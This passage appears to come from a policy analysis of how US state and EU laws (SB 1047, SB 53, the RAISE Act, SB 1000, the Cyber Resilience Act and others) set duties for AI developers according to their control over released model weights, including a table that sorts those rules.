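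The duty of care was the same on paper for hosts and publishers, but in practice it would have been stricter for publishers, who would have had to be confident before release that nobody could cheaply make the model dangerous. This fits the argument for worst-case testing quite well. It also explains why supporters of open models fought the bill even though the shutdown duty hardly affected them. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Governor Newsom vetoed the bill as overreaching, and the senator who wrote it called it a liability law and its successor, SB 53, a transparency law.

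SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), it mainly requires developers of large models to publish how they manage risks, explain how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents. These duties are the same for open and hosted models, and making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deploying it. The only detail that depends on how a model is released is the requirement that large developers explain how they protect unreleased weights.

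New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect on January 1, 2027, also place their duties on large developers and have no separate duties for open weights. New York's law will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days for most reports. Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028. A small lab that publishes a very capable model could therefore avoid the heaviest duties in these states, even though its weights are just as hard to recall as a large company's.

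### When a licensee breaks the rules

California's less prominent AI Transparency Act has changed in a way that bears directly on lost control. It requires image, video and audio generators to put a hidden mark in what they make, so that people can check where it came from. The 2024 version, which Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment* reproduces, required a developer to revoke a license within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had modified its system so that it could no longer add the mark.

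A developer that uses a standard open-source license can't do that. *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now* discusses a later draft, which still required termination, and explains that permission under the widely used Apache and MIT licenses is irrevocable and that the developer can't order later recipients to stop passing copies on. An open-source developer that learned of a violation would have had no lawful way to comply.

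SB 1000 took effect on September 30, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a developer that knows an identifiable licensee has broken the rule has 72 hours to either end the licensee's permission or notify the licensee that it is breaking the law. A licensee that gets a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and must tell the developer which it did. If the licensee doesn't report back, or reports that it did neither, the developer must inform the state's attorney general.

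Of the laws discussed here, this is probably the closest to a residual duty. The developer has to use the means it still has, but it doesn't have to do the impossible. If those means fail, someone with the power to compel the licensee takes over. The same design could work for Larch. A publisher that knows a particular host has ignored the correction would notify the host, wait a few days and then tell a regulator.

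The law is weaker on finding violations. Developers don't have to monitor or investigate what licensees do, and the duty begins only when a developer actually knows of a violation by a licensee it can identify. This reasonably protects volunteers, but it also gives a large company a reason not to look for violations.

### Age checks and open-source stewards

California's age-attestation law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Operating systems will have to collect a user's age at account setup and pass an age range to app stores and developers. AB 1856, the amendment that exempts freely modifiable software, became law on September 10, 2026. The text that CalMatters (2026) hosts limits the duty in two separate ways.

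The first limit applies the duty only to operating systems with an account setup feature. This closely matches ability to comply, since a system without accounts has no natural moment to ask for a user's age. The second limit is the exemption, which depends only on the license. The digital rights group EFF welcomed the exemption while the bill was still before the legislature, but thought it unclear what would happen when a company builds an open-source operating system into a commercial product. Slater reports that Colorado took a similar approach in its age-attestation legislation.

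The first limit would have been enough for most volunteer projects. The second probably gives them more certainty, because a programmer can read a license but may not know whether a court would call some login screen an account setup feature. But the second limit also lets companies that have control avoid the duty by choosing a license, so copying it into a law about dangerous models would be a mistake.

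The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, makes finer distinctions. Most of it applies from December 2027. A company that sells open-source software has a manufacturer's duties. The Act also creates a category of open-source software stewards. The European Commission describes them as legal persons that give sustained support to the development of open-source products intended for commercial use and play a main role in keeping those products viable. A typical steward is a foundation that looks after widely used free software.

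Stewards have lighter duties, some of which depend expressly on what the steward does. Article 24 of the Act (European Union, 2024) requires stewards to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting "to the extent that they are involved in the development" of the product. They must report severe incidents only if these affect the computer systems they provide for developing it. So a foundation that runs a project's code server has to report a severe break-in there, but not one at a company that uses the finished software.

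This matches duties to control much more closely than an exemption by license does. It would suit a nonprofit that maintains an open-weight model for businesses to build on, such as a foundation that took over Larch from its original developer. The foundation would report attacks on its own servers and flaws in the part of the model it works on, but it would not have to monitor what thousands of users do.

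### Sorting the rules

Two of the laws lighten duties for open release without considering how much control the developer has. They don't fit any of the three types, which are laws that grade duties by control, laws that set the same duties for everyone, and laws that are stricter for open release.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Type | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU product liability, later defects | Applies to products marketed after 8 December | Graded by control | Ability to supply updates, or consent to a change |
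| US duty to warn after sale | Many courts recognize it | Graded by control | Whether the seller can identify and reach users |
| AI Act, technical documentation | In force | Lighter for open release | License and published information |
| AI Act, systemic-risk duties | In force | Same for all | The model's abilities, presumed from computing |
| Code of Practice, protection of weights | Voluntary | Graded by control | Whether the weights are still secret |
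| SB 1047, shutdown | Vetoed in 2024 | Graded by control | Which copies the developer controls |
| SB 1047, care over modified copies | Vetoed in 2024 | Same for all on paper, stricter for open release in practice | Risk from the model and its derivatives |
| SB 53 | In force | Same for all | Computing and revenue |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Take effect on January 1, 2027 | Same for all | Mainly the developer's size |
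| SB 1000, licensees | In force | Graded by control | Knowledge of an identifiable licensee's violation |
| California age attestation | Begins on January 1, 2027 | Partly graded, and lighter for open release | Account setup, and license |
| Cyber Resilience Act, stewards | Applies from December 2027 | Graded by control | Involvement in development and systems provided |

None of these rules expressly requires more of a developer because it is about to give up control. The argument that an irreversible release needs more care beforehand has therefore had little direct effect on them. SB 1047's provisions on modified copies came closest, but the bill did not become law. A regulator could still get some of the same effect from the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks, by giving a publisher no credit for safeguards that users can remove.

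The laws match the arguments better on duties after release. They mostly avoid requiring publishers to repair or switch off copies they can't reach, and several impose a smaller duty instead. The EU directive also rejects the defense that someone else did the final harm, at least when the product is defective. These lawmakers could write the relevant kind of control into each duty, whereas the human rights courts spent decades arguing over whether a state had jurisdiction at all.

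### Where giving up control still pays

A developer would have lighter duties under these laws if it published a model instead of hosting it. It would no longer have to guard the weights under the Code of Practice, and if it kept no list of users, it would have fewer people to warn under the American rule. Under SB 1000, it could avoid most of the work by not learning what its licensees do. Publishing reduces its duties much less under the EU directive, because the developer remains responsible for any flaw that was already in the model on day 0.

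Legislators could remove some of these savings without burdening volunteers. They could extend the duty to warn to anyone a reasonable developer would have kept a way to contact, and expand SB 1000's knowledge requirement to cover reports that a large developer received but chose not to open. No similar change is needed for the weights, since the saving there comes from a cost that no longer serves any purpose. That saving is better addressed when the developer decides whether to publish.

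Uniform rules can also favor the developer that sees fewer of its model's incidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a host's model and a publisher's model each cause 12 incidents in a year that state law requires the developers to report. The host detects nine through monitoring and reports them. The publisher learns of two from the news and reports those. Both have complied, since neither can report an incident it hasn't discovered. But anyone comparing the totals will think the publisher's model is safer, and the host may see less reason to pay for monitoring. A regulator that collects these reports should therefore also require each developer to explain how it looks for incidents, and should be cautious about treating a low count as evidence of safety.
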